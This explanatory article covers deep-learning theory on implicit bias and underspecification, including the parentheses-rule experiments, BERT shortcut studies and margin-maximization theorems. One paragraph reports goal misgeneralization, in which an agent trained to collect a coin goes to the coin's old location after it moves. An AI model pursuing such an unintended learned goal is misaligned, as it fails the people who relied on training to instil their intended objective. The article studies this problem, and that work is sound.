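# How the geometry of late training shapes which rule a neural network learns

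## Why training data does not settle what a network learns

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples, and modern networks have so many weights that training can often fit every example. But several different rules can fit every training example and still give different answers on other inputs. Over the past decade or so, researchers in deep-learning theory have tried to work out which of these rules a network learns. Much of their work is on the geometry of the end of training, including how widely the network separates its classes, how its internal features line up, and how the error surface curves around the final weights. They hope to use such properties to predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs, and perhaps to change the outcome by changing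 the properties.

### The vocabulary of training

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between simple processing units, which are arranged in layers. The layers turn an input, such as an image converted to a list of numbers, into a score for each possible answer, and the network gives the answer with the highest score.

The loss is a single number that measures how bad the scores are on the training examples. Classification usually uses cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. This gives a loss of 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, and zero only for a probability of exactly 1.

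Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. People mostly use variants of this method. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and Adam also rescales the step separately for each weight. An epoch is one pass through all the examples.

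Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only while the loss gradient keeps pushing it away from zero. The random seed is a number that determines the random parts of a training run, mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples.

Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network gets right. Developers also hold back a test set from the same source to check that the network has not merely memorised the training examples. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share it gets right on inputs from a different source, where features that predicted the answer in training may no longer do so. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that the training objective, by definition, does not determine out-of-distribution accuracy, because developers compute the objective only on data from the original source.

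### Two features that always agree

A toy network with two weights is enough to show the whole problem. Suppose the training set contains only red circles, labelled +1, and blue squares, labelled −1. Let x₁ be the shape (+1 for a circle, −1 for a square) and x₂ the colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue). The network computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative.

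On every training example the score points the right way by the same amount, w₁ + w₂. The cross-entropy loss is therefore log(1 + e^−(w₁+w₂)), which depends on the sum of the weights and on nothing else. Here are three settings with the same sum:

| w₁ (shape) | w₂ (colour) | Training loss | Score for a blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | +4 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0 |

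"Go by shape" and "go by colour" are candidate rules, meaning input-output rules that fit the training data equally well but disagree on some other inputs. Here they disagree on blue circles and red squares, the separating inputs. Even a million more red circles would not show which rule is right, because both rules label them the same way. A single labelled blue circle would be enough, but developers often don't have one or don't know to look for one.

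So something other than the data has to break the tie, and here it is the random starting weights. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so gradient descent adds the same amount to each at every step, and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. That difference is the score for a blue circle, so the random seed that sets the starting weights also determines which rule the network applies to blue circles. With weight decay, the difference shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step, and the score drifts toward zero, which favors neither rule.

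If colour is recorded as ±3 instead of ±1, the examples carry the same information, but the slope for the colour weight is three times as large. Starting from zero, the weights grow in the proportion 1 to 3, say to c for shape and 3c for colour. A blue circle then scores c − 9c = −8c, so the network classifies it by colour. Given enough steps, this happens from any starting weights, so the seed no longer determines which rule the network learns.

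This sort of preference is usually called implicit bias. It is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions over others that fit equally well, even though no term in the loss favors them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, attributes it to the algorithm, the starting weights, the path taken and the way the model is parameterized. To show the effect of parameterization, Zhao uses the problem of finding x₁ and x₂ such that x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. Gradient descent on the two numbers, starting from zero with very small steps, reaches (1/5, 2/5), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. If each number is instead written as the square of another number, and gradient descent runs on those new numbers from a start close to zero, the result approaches (0, 1/2). The equation and the loss are the same in both runs. Many authors call implicit bias "regularization", but Zhao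 warns against taking the word as praise, because a procedure can have a definite preference for solutions that do badly on new data.

### The same thing in real networks

Image networks also tend to favour one feature when two carry the same information. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes experiments on artificial images in which two of shape, colour and texture both predicted the label perfectly. After training, the experimenters tested how easily they could read each feature from the network's internal activity. Colour was always much easier to read than shape, and shape much easier than texture. The less readable feature was sometimes harder to recover than it had been before training, although it predicted the label just as well. Untrained networks showed the same order, which suggests that the architecture favoured some features before training began.

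D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 with four infectious days fits as well as 0.35 with ten. Two such pairs in the paper fit the same early data identically but forecast peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The forecast depended on the initial value of D used in the fitting procedure.

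They found the same pattern in real data. They built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure, which differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable gene variants they used. All were about equally accurate on British participants in a large health database. Their accuracy varied far more on other participants, and a predictor's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135). They also trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in random seed. The copies scored 75.9% on the ordinary test images, give or take 0.11 points, but their accuracy on altered images differed substantially.

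The image result is a less clear example than the red circles, because networks that get a quarter of the test images wrong may each get different images wrong, so they may already differ on ordinary inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained small language-model-style networks to judge strings of parentheses, a task that two rules solve perfectly, and found that depth, weight decay and seed all affected which rule a network learned.

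D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong rule fits the training data better than the right one. For example, some skin-cancer classifiers have relied on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink is a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in training but not where people will use the network. It may add information that the picture of the lesion lacks, in which case a network that ignores it will do worse on the training data. When candidate rules fit equally well, implicit bias alone determines which one the network learns.

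For AI systems that act on people's behalf, the rule a network learns may be something like a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of goal misgeneralization in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that place" had earned the same reward throughout training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that for more capable systems, too, several goals are consistent with the rewards, and the system's inductive biases (its built-in preferences among solutions) determine which one generalises. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, frame the problem of getting AI to do what people want as whether success on the requirements used in training extends to requirements the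 system has never encountered. They consider understanding when it does an open challenge. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, conclude that ordinary testing cannot give enough assurance, since two networks can perform equally well on the training set and compute their answers in essentially different ways. If they are right, a measurable property of a network that indicates how it computes its answers would be very useful.

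### Why training continues after every answer is right

A network trained with cross-entropy keeps changing after it gets every training example right. In the two-feature example, any positive sum w₁ + w₂ classifies every example correctly, but the loss is 0.018 when the sum is 4, 0.0003 when it is 8, and about a ten-millionth when it is 16. Increasing the sum always lowers the loss, and no finite weights bring it to zero.

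*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent makes the weights of a linear classifier grow without limit whenever some set of weights can classify all the training data perfectly. Adding a small multiple of these perfect weights to the current weights raises the score for the right answer on every example, so every term of the loss falls. The slope in that direction is therefore never zero, and gradient descent has no flat spot where it could stop. After t steps, the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, while the size of the weights has grown only as the logarithm of t.

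The theorem covers linear models, but Soudry and colleagues saw similar behavior in a deep network trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The training error was 0% at both epoch 2,000 and epoch 4,000. Between the two, the training loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003 and the size of the last layer's weights rose from 25.9 to 27.54. The error on held-out images barely changed (8.92% to 8.9%), while the loss on them rose from 1.01 to 1.18. Larger weights are enough to explain this rise, because they increase the probability the network assigns to its remaining wrong answers.

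Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doesn't change any of its answers, including those on separating inputs. Changing the direction of the weights, meaning their proportions to one another, can change the answers, and the direction may keep turning long after the training error reaches zero. This is why the late part of training gets so much attention. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) defines the terminal phase as the part of training after every training example is classified correctly, while the loss keeps falling. Its measurements count the phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% on the largest dataset), because some of the images are mislabeled and a network may never fit them all.

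Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero in proportion to their size. At some point this pull balances the push from the loss, so training approaches finite weights with a loss slightly above zero. Papyan and colleagues used weight decay in their experiments, as is common, whereas the theorem of Soudry and colleagues assumes none. Training approaches a limit in both cases, and endpoint geometry refers to the geometric properties of that limit: its margins, the arrangement of its features, and the shape of the loss around it.

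### What might do the selecting

There are five main proposals for which property of late training predicts the rule:

- Margin: training favours the rule that clears its hardest training example by the most, once the size of the weights is divided out. Soudry and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers.
- Optimizer geometry: different algorithms measure the length of a step differently, and *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) relates the solution that each one reaches to its way of measuring.
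- Neural collapse: late in training, the last-layer features of each class shrink toward a single point and the points spread out symmetrically, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues found across seven image datasets.
- Late drift: the network goes on moving among solutions that all fit perfectly, and may swap one rule for another on the way.
- Volume: some rules take up more of the space of possible weights than others. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss a theory in which a roomier, simpler solution can beat a more accurate one while data are scarce.

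These five proposals are compatible, and the first two overlap a good deal because the optimizer determines which kind of margin grows.

Testing any of these accounts takes the same steps. Researchers first write down the candidate rules and collect separating inputs, before looking at what the network does with them. They then derive a prediction from the theory. With colour recorded as ±3, for example, the largest-margin account predicts that blue circles will get the answer −1. Next, they check that the theory's conditions hold, because a theorem about plain gradient descent without weight decay may be of little use for predicting a run that used Adam with weight decay. They then train with several seeds and measure both the geometric property and the answers on the separating inputs. Finally, they change the property on purpose, by rescaling a feature or switching the optimizer, keep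 everything else as fixed as possible, and see whether the rule changes too. Without this intervention, it is hard to tell whether the property helps to select the rule or merely accompanies it.

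## Testing which of two rules a network has learned

To find out which of two rules a network has learned, researchers look at its answers to separating inputs, on which the two rules give different answers. They first have to state both rules precisely enough that a short program could apply them, and keep every separating input out of the training data. They also have to check each seed's score, because an average can hide two groups of seeds that behave in opposite ways.

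### Two rules for parentheses

Li and colleagues ran this test with strings of parentheses. The network reads a string and either accepts or rejects it, and two rules fit the training data:

- Equal-Count accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
- Nested also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. This is the usual test of whether parentheses match up.

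| String | Equal-Count | Nested | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | training |
| `(()(` | reject | reject | training |
| `())(` | accept | reject | final test only |

Each network made five passes through a training set of 200,000 different strings of up to 40 parentheses. The final test had 1,000 separating strings like the one in the last row. A network's score is the share it rejects, so a pure Nested network scores 100% and a pure Equal-Count network scores 0%.

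The networks were tiny transformers, the design behind modern language models, with between 53,000 and 153,000 weights. They had one, two or three layers, each with two or four attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the string). Li and colleagues used a weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01, and trained each of the 18 combinations of layers, heads and weight decay 15 times, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind they were trained on.

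### What the 270 networks did

On the separating strings, 66 networks scored exactly 0%, and 28 scored 90% or more, though only three rejected every string. Li and colleagues also plotted the networks so that those with similar answers lay close together. The networks formed a separate group for each rule, and the researchers conclude that there is no continuum between following a rule and not following it. The deeper networks fit this conclusion less well. By the paper's counts, about 130 of the 180 networks with two or three layers scored between 10% and 90%, so they applied neither rule consistently.

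Depth had a large effect on which rule the networks learned. None of the 90 one-layer networks learned Nested, and 61 of them always applied Equal-Count. Two-layer networks leaned toward Nested more than three-layer networks did. The three-layer group was the most mixed, with 20 networks below 10% and 13 at 90% or above. The number of attention heads had no significant effect.

Weight decay favoured Equal-Count in networks with one or three layers and Nested in networks with two. If weight decay pushes networks toward simpler solutions, as people often say, then which rule is simpler depends on the network and not just on the rules. The random seed also mattered, since changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could move the score by more than 90 points.

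Of the 30 one-layer networks without weight decay, 18 followed an unexpected third rule on separating strings, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis and rejecting the rest. They can't have used this First-Symbol rule on strings of the training type, because it wrongly accepts half of the strings that should be rejected. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is a leftover from early training, which the network learned to override on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Many one-layer networks that ended with Equal-Count seem to have passed through a First-Symbol stage, which supports this explanation. So does the fact that the rule never survived in networks with weight decay, which tends to remove parts that the network no longer needs.

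### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule from its attention heads, without using any separating strings. For each position in the string, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over the positions up to that point and collects information from them in those proportions. The networks give their answer at an end marker after the last parenthesis, so the weights at that marker show which parentheses feed into the answer.

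A string violates Nested at any position where the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones. In `())(` this happens at the third symbol. Some heads separated the violations from the other positions by giving every violation more weight than any other position, or every violation less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the training-type strings that contained both violations and other positions.

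They predicted that a network with at least one hierarchical head would use Nested, meaning it would reject more than half of the separating strings. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head did. About a third of the Nested networks had no such head, so the prediction missed them.

They also compared this with two other ways of predicting the rule. One used general statistics of the attention weights, such as the largest weight, and the other used only the training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay). Each number below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen Nested network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

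| Information used | New networks, settings seen before | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already trained many networks with the same settings can predict better from the settings than from the attention heads. The 0.54 is less informative than it looks because the networks in each new combination had the same depth and weight decay. They differed only in their number of heads, which hardly matters, so the settings provided almost no basis for ranking them. The attention patterns are useful for telling apart networks trained in the same way.

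Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads carry out the Nested rule by making every head spread its weight equally, which removes the pattern, and then testing the networks again. Some networks had heads that gave violations more weight, and their scores on the separating strings fell, as they would if the heads helped carry out the rule. But most hierarchical heads favoured violations only when the whole string had too many closing parentheses. Separating strings have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so these heads usually favoured the other positions on them. Networks with heads that behaved this way rejected more separating strings after the change, which shows that the heads had been interfering with the Nested rule even though their presence was a good sign that a network used it.

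The rule could survive because a transformer can check nesting without uneven attention, using other parts of the network. It is unclear why the unhelpful heads exist, but Li and colleagues suggest they are either a side effect of learning Nested or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. On strings of the training type, equalising the attention lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on average, so an experiment on familiar data would have missed most of the effect. Margins and other geometric properties could be misleading in the same way.

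### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions, following the training procedure in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). In training, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule, which is correct English). The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

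All 79 networks were perfect on ordinary sentences, but on sentences that separate the two rules, they again fell into two groups. In 59 of the networks, a head put more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question began, and 76% of these networks mostly used the hierarchical rule. Judging by the paper's figures, about 40% of the other 20 did too. Having such a head therefore helps predict which rule a network uses, but much less reliably than in the parentheses task. Removing this attention pattern changed the scores by less than one percentage point on average.

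Qin and colleagues also trained their networks to copy statements, which doesn't involve moving a verb. None of 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when no copied statement had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" above, but most seeds learned it when every copied statement had one. So when two rules fit one task equally well, another task in the same training run can affect which rule the network learns.

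### Earlier evidence from language and images

Researchers had seen large differences between seeds before anyone tried to predict them. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model Google had trained on a large amount of text, and trained 100 copies further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences.

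One shortcut in this task is to answer yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", because the first sentence does not imply the second. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies scored from 0% to 66%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best copies still relied partly on the shortcut.

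Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for a geometric difference between these same copies by measuring the loss along a straight line from one copy's weights to another's. The loss stayed low between two copies that relied heavily on word overlap, and between two that relied on it least. It rose in the middle of the line between a copy from each group, as if the groups lay in separate valleys. A copy's valley predicted its use of the shortcut better than sharpness (how steeply the loss curves upward around the final weights) did. Juneja and colleagues note that the two valleys also differed in ordinary accuracy, so the valley may not be specific to the shortcut.

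D'Amour and colleagues turned such comparisons into a general procedure. They retrained a model with changes that shouldn't matter, usually a new seed, confirmed that the copies did equally well on ordinary test data, and compared them on tests aimed at a particular weakness. Among 100 copies of a larger BERT, ordinary accuracy ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%, and a copy's rank on ordinary accuracy was almost uncorrelated with its rank on the word-overlap tests (0.07). Part of the variation came from the seed of BERT's original training. The accuracy of their 50 image classifiers varied about 24 times as much on heavily pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. This variation makes it hard to trust a single copy, but it does not show that each copy follows a definite rule.

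### How the test can mislead

Training too few seeds is probably the most common mistake. If one run in five learns the rarer rule, an experiment with three runs will miss it about half the time, and one with 15 runs about 4% of the time. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. Anyone who trained only one network per size would probably have thought the ability appeared suddenly.

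Averages can also mislead when scores fall into two groups. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) retrained 100 three-layer networks on the original mix of training strings for the parentheses task, before also managing to steer the task by changing that mix. The average score on the original mix was 31%, but most of the networks had low scores typical of Equal-Count and a smaller group had high scores typical of Nested, so the average describes neither group. A histogram usually makes such a split obvious. Hartigan's dip test checks for it formally by measuring how far the results are from the closest distribution with a single peak. Zhao and colleagues used the test on 80 retrained copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5, and confirmed that there were two groups.

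Even the histogram can be unclear when some runs haven't settled on a rule. When Qin and colleagues mixed the two types of copied statement, some networks kept swinging between the rules and could end with almost any score. The clusters at 0% and 100% stood out only after the researchers set those runs aside. It therefore helps to record the score throughout training as well as at the end.

The separating inputs can also differ from the training data in ways unrelated to the rules. In the parentheses task, the Nested answer to every separating string is "reject", so a network that rejects anything unfamiliar would look like a perfect Nested network. Li and colleagues found that networks did tend to reject separating strings early in training, before most networks had settled on any rule. About 55% of the separating strings happened to start with a closing parenthesis, so a First-Symbol network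 scored about 55%, which looks like guessing unless its answers are sorted by first symbol.

The sentence task has a better control, because it includes pairs where word overlap gives the right answer. Every copy that McCoy and colleagues trained accepted at least 93% of those pairs, so the copies that did well on swapped sentences were not just answering "no" more often. The test also includes several types of pair on which the shortcut fails, and results vary a lot between types. The copies got up to 66% of the swapped sentences right, but at most 4% of the pairs whose first sentence was passive, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply that the senators helped the managers. A researcher who tested only swapped sentences could have concluded that some copies had largely stopped using the shortcut.

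## Predicting the outcome from the largest margin

The margin has a more complete theory than the other proposed predictors. For a linear classifier trained with plain gradient descent, a theorem gives the final direction of the weights from the training data alone, so a researcher can work out the classifier's answer to a separating input before training starts. Parts of the theorem extend to deep networks, but with weaker conclusions, and a real training run may stop long before they apply.

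### The largest margin in a linear classifier

If colour is recorded as ±3 in the earlier example of shapes and colours, every red circle is the point (1, 3) with label +1, and every blue square is (−1, −3) with label −1. For a classifier with weights (w₁, w₂), the label times the output is w₁ + 3w₂ on every training example. The margin is this amount divided by the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂²).

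| Weights | Rule | Margin | Score for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | shape only | 1 | +2 |
| (0, 1) | colour only | 3 | −1 |
| (1, 3) | both, mostly colour | 3.16 | −1 |

The direction (1, 3) has the largest margin, because w₁ + 3w₂ is greatest for a given length when the weights point the same way as the examples. The theory therefore predicts that the weights end up proportional to (1, 3). The test point (2, −1) is clearly a circle and pale blue. With weights (1, 3), it scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, so it is classified as a square. Colour determines the result even though the shape value is twice as large in magnitude.

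The prediction again depends on the units. If colour were recorded as ±1, the same pale blue circle would be (2, −⅓), and the largest-margin weights, proportional to (1, 1), would give it a positive score.

### Why gradient descent heads there

Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to the largest-margin direction for any dataset that a linear classifier can separate. The argument is easier to follow if we flip the sign of every example with label −1, so that a positive score always means a right answer. For a large score s, the cross-entropy loss is almost exactly e⁻ˢ, so each example x pushes the weights in the direction of x with a strength of about e⁻ˢ.

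An example with a score of 10 pushes about 22,000 times as hard as one with a score of 20. When the weights double in size, the scores become 20 and 40, and the ratio rises to nearly 500 million. Since the weights grow without limit, eventually only the examples with the lowest scores have a noticeable effect. These are the support vectors, the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The starting weights also become negligible, so the final direction of the weights is a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients.

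A short calculation shows that such a direction has the largest margin. Scale the final weights to a vector ŵ that scores exactly 1 on each support vector, and write it as ŵ = Σαₙxₙ, with every αₙ at least zero. Let u be any other weights that score at least 1 on every example. Then u·ŵ = Σαₙ(u·xₙ) ≥ Σαₙ. Replacing u with ŵ gives ŵ·ŵ = Σαₙ. So u·ŵ ≥ ‖ŵ‖², which requires u to be at least as long as ŵ. Since no shorter weights score at least 1 on every example, ŵ has the largest margin. The support vector machine, an older method, computes the same ŵ directly, so a researcher can get the prediction from standard software without running gradient descent.

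The limit doesn't depend on the starting weights, or on the step size if it is small enough. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (2023) proves the same limit for large constant steps. The shape of the loss matters more. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018) showed that the result fails for losses that fall off much more slowly than an exponential, because examples far from the decision boundary then keep influencing the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies how other optimizers can favour other kinds of margin.

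A standard support vector machine can predict the wrong boundary because of how it handles the bias, the constant that classifiers usually add to the score. Gradient descent treats the bias as one more weight and counts it in the length of the weight vector, while the standard machine leaves it out, so the two can give different boundaries.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) connects the theorem to generalization through known bounds on the error of large-margin classifiers. These bounds usually apply to new inputs from the same source as the training data, so they don't help decide whether the pale blue circle should count as a circle. A large margin can also favour a shortcut.

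### How long it takes

Each step raises the lowest score s by an amount proportional to e⁻ˢ. This means that eˢ grows by a roughly constant amount per step, which is why s grows only as log t after t steps. In full, the theorem is

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where, for almost every dataset, the leftover part ρ(t) stays bounded. It includes whatever remains of the starting weights. Its share of the total shrinks only as 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves the error in the direction, and halving it again takes a trillion.

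The two-feature example shows how severe this can be. If the weights start at (5, 0), which favours shape, and the step size is 1, gradient descent can only add multiples of (1, 3). After it has added g × (1, 3) in total, the training examples score 5 + 10g and the test point (2, −1) scores 10 − g. The test point's predicted class changes at g = 10, when the training score is 105 and the loss is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Reaching that point takes about 4 × 10⁴⁴ steps. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, rounding would stop the weights from moving long before then, when the test point still scores about +8. If the weights start at (0, 0) instead, they point in exactly the right direction after one step.

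Weight decay makes a large difference because it gradually removes the starting weights. If it removes 0.01% of each weight per step, the test point changes sides after about 24,000 steps. But constant weight decay also keeps the weights finite, so examples farther from the boundary keep some influence. Soudry and colleagues point out that the result is generally not the largest-margin solution, except in the limit where the decay goes to zero. In this example, all the training points are equally far from the boundary, so there are no farther examples to pull the result away from the largest-margin solution.

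Progress is slow mainly because the gradient vanishes along with the loss, so larger steps also help. Nacson and colleagues proved that, for linear models with an exponential loss, growing steps improve the convergence rate from 1/log t to log t/√t. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, tried a similar schedule on small image networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With a fixed step size, the margin (adjusted for the size of the weights) was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and still rising. With steps that grew as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012, and the training loss went below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

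In an ordinary run, a flat loss curve is poor evidence that the network has settled on a rule, since the loss can be tiny while the direction of the weights is still far from its limit. Soudry and colleagues advise against using a plateau in the training loss, or a rise in the validation loss, to decide when to stop, and recommend watching the validation error instead. For separating inputs, the theorem is probably best treated as a forecast of which way the answers will drift, while the starting weights and the length of the run determine how far.

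### Extending the theorem to deep networks

In a deep network, the weights of different layers multiply one another, so doubling them all more than doubles the scores. The theory is simplest for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the scores by cᴸ for some fixed L. A common example is a network without biases whose units are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. L is then the number of layers, so doubling all the weights of a three-layer network multiplies its scores by eight.

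To compare margins fairly, Lyu and Li divide out this growth. With θ for all the weights together and f for the network's score, the normalized margin is

γ(θ) = minₙ yₙ f(θ; xₙ) / ‖θ‖ᴸ,

where yₙ is the label, +1 or −1, of example n. With more than two classes, the right answer's score minus the highest wrong score takes the place of yₙf.

Their theorem assumes a homogeneous network, a loss with an exponential tail such as cross-entropy, and that the loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. It covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, an idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For steps of ordinary size, it requires a smooth network.

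From that moment on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never falls. The smoothed version replaces the lowest score with the logarithm of one over the loss, which is nearly the same number when the loss is small. Lyu and Li prove this by splitting the movement of the weights into growth along their current direction and turning away from it. Dividing by ‖θ‖ᴸ cancels the effect of growth, and turning always raises the smoothed margin. The length of the weights grows as (log t)^(1/L), even more slowly than in a linear classifier.

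This leaves open whether the direction of the weights converges. Lyu and Li found a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction converges under gradient flow if the network satisfies a technical condition that excludes endless oscillation. Networks built from the usual homogeneous layers satisfy this condition, so their answer to each separating input eventually stops changing, unless the limiting score for that input is exactly zero.

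The network may settle on a rule late in training, though. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units on simple artificial data, and its decision boundary kept changing after the network first got every example right. They also tracked the margins of all the CIFAR10 training images, and these settled in both a homogeneous network and a DenseNet. Their theorem does not cover the DenseNet, which has biases and skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it).

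*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to many non-homogeneous networks. In a two-layer network, doubling all the weights quadruples the main part of the score but only doubles a bias added at the end. As the weights grow, that bias matters less, and the network behaves more like a homogeneous one. Cai and colleagues prove that the margin rises almost steadily and the direction of the weights converges once the loss is below a threshold that depends on how far the network is from homogeneous. Their result covers biases, skip connections and several smooth replacements for ReLU, but not the standard form of attention or normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal activity. It therefore does not apply to ordinary transformers.

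### When the limit is not the largest margin

For a linear classifier, the limit of training has the largest possible margin. For deep networks, the theorems show only that the limit is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, where no small change in the weights improves the margin to first order. Such a point could have the largest margin, but it could also be a lower local maximum or a saddle point.

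In the example of red circles and blue squares, suppose each feature passes through its own pair of weights, so the score is u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂. For the training examples this comes to u₁v₁ + 3u₂v₂. The normalized margin is largest, at 1.5, when the network uses colour alone. But if both colour weights start at zero, they stay there, because the slope for each is proportional to the other. The network then learns to use shape, with a margin of 0.5, and labels the pale blue circle (2, −1) a circle. This solution is a KKT point, but it isn't even a local maximum, because raising u₂ and v₂ slightly together would increase the margin.

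Nobody starts training with weights at exactly zero. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) show in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that the problem goes away for two-layer networks like this one if no unit's weights are zero in the limit. They also prove that fully connected networks without ReLU, of any depth, always reach the largest margin. But they give a dataset on which a two-layer network with ReLU and random starting weights has a fixed chance of ending at a KKT point that is not a local maximum. In that example, one hidden unit's weights never change while another's grow without limit, so the first unit's share of the total shrinks to zero. For ReLU networks, the theorem therefore narrows down where training can end but doesn't always determine which rule the network will apply.

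The size of the starting weights causes a more practical problem. In *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) studied networks in which each feature has its own chain of weights, as above, arranged so that every score starts at zero. Large starting weights change little relative to their size early in training, so the network behaves like an ordinary linear classifier and heads for that classifier's largest-margin direction, here (1, 3). Much later it turns toward the direction that maximizes the full network's margin, here colour alone.

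Both directions label (2, −1) a square, but they give different labels to (4, −1), an even more definite circle. Weights of (1, 3) give it a score of +1, and colour alone gives it −1. For a two-layer network of this type, with every weight starting at α, we can calculate exactly when the answer changes. The effective weights are 2α² sinh(a) for shape and 2α² sinh(3a) for colour, where a increases throughout training. While a is small, the weights stay close to the ratio 1 to 3. Later, the colour weight grows exponentially relative to the shape weight. The score for (4, −1) crosses zero when the effective weights are α² and 4α², which gives a training score of 13α².

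| Starting size α | Training loss when (4, −1) changes sides |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.000002 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁵⁶⁵ |

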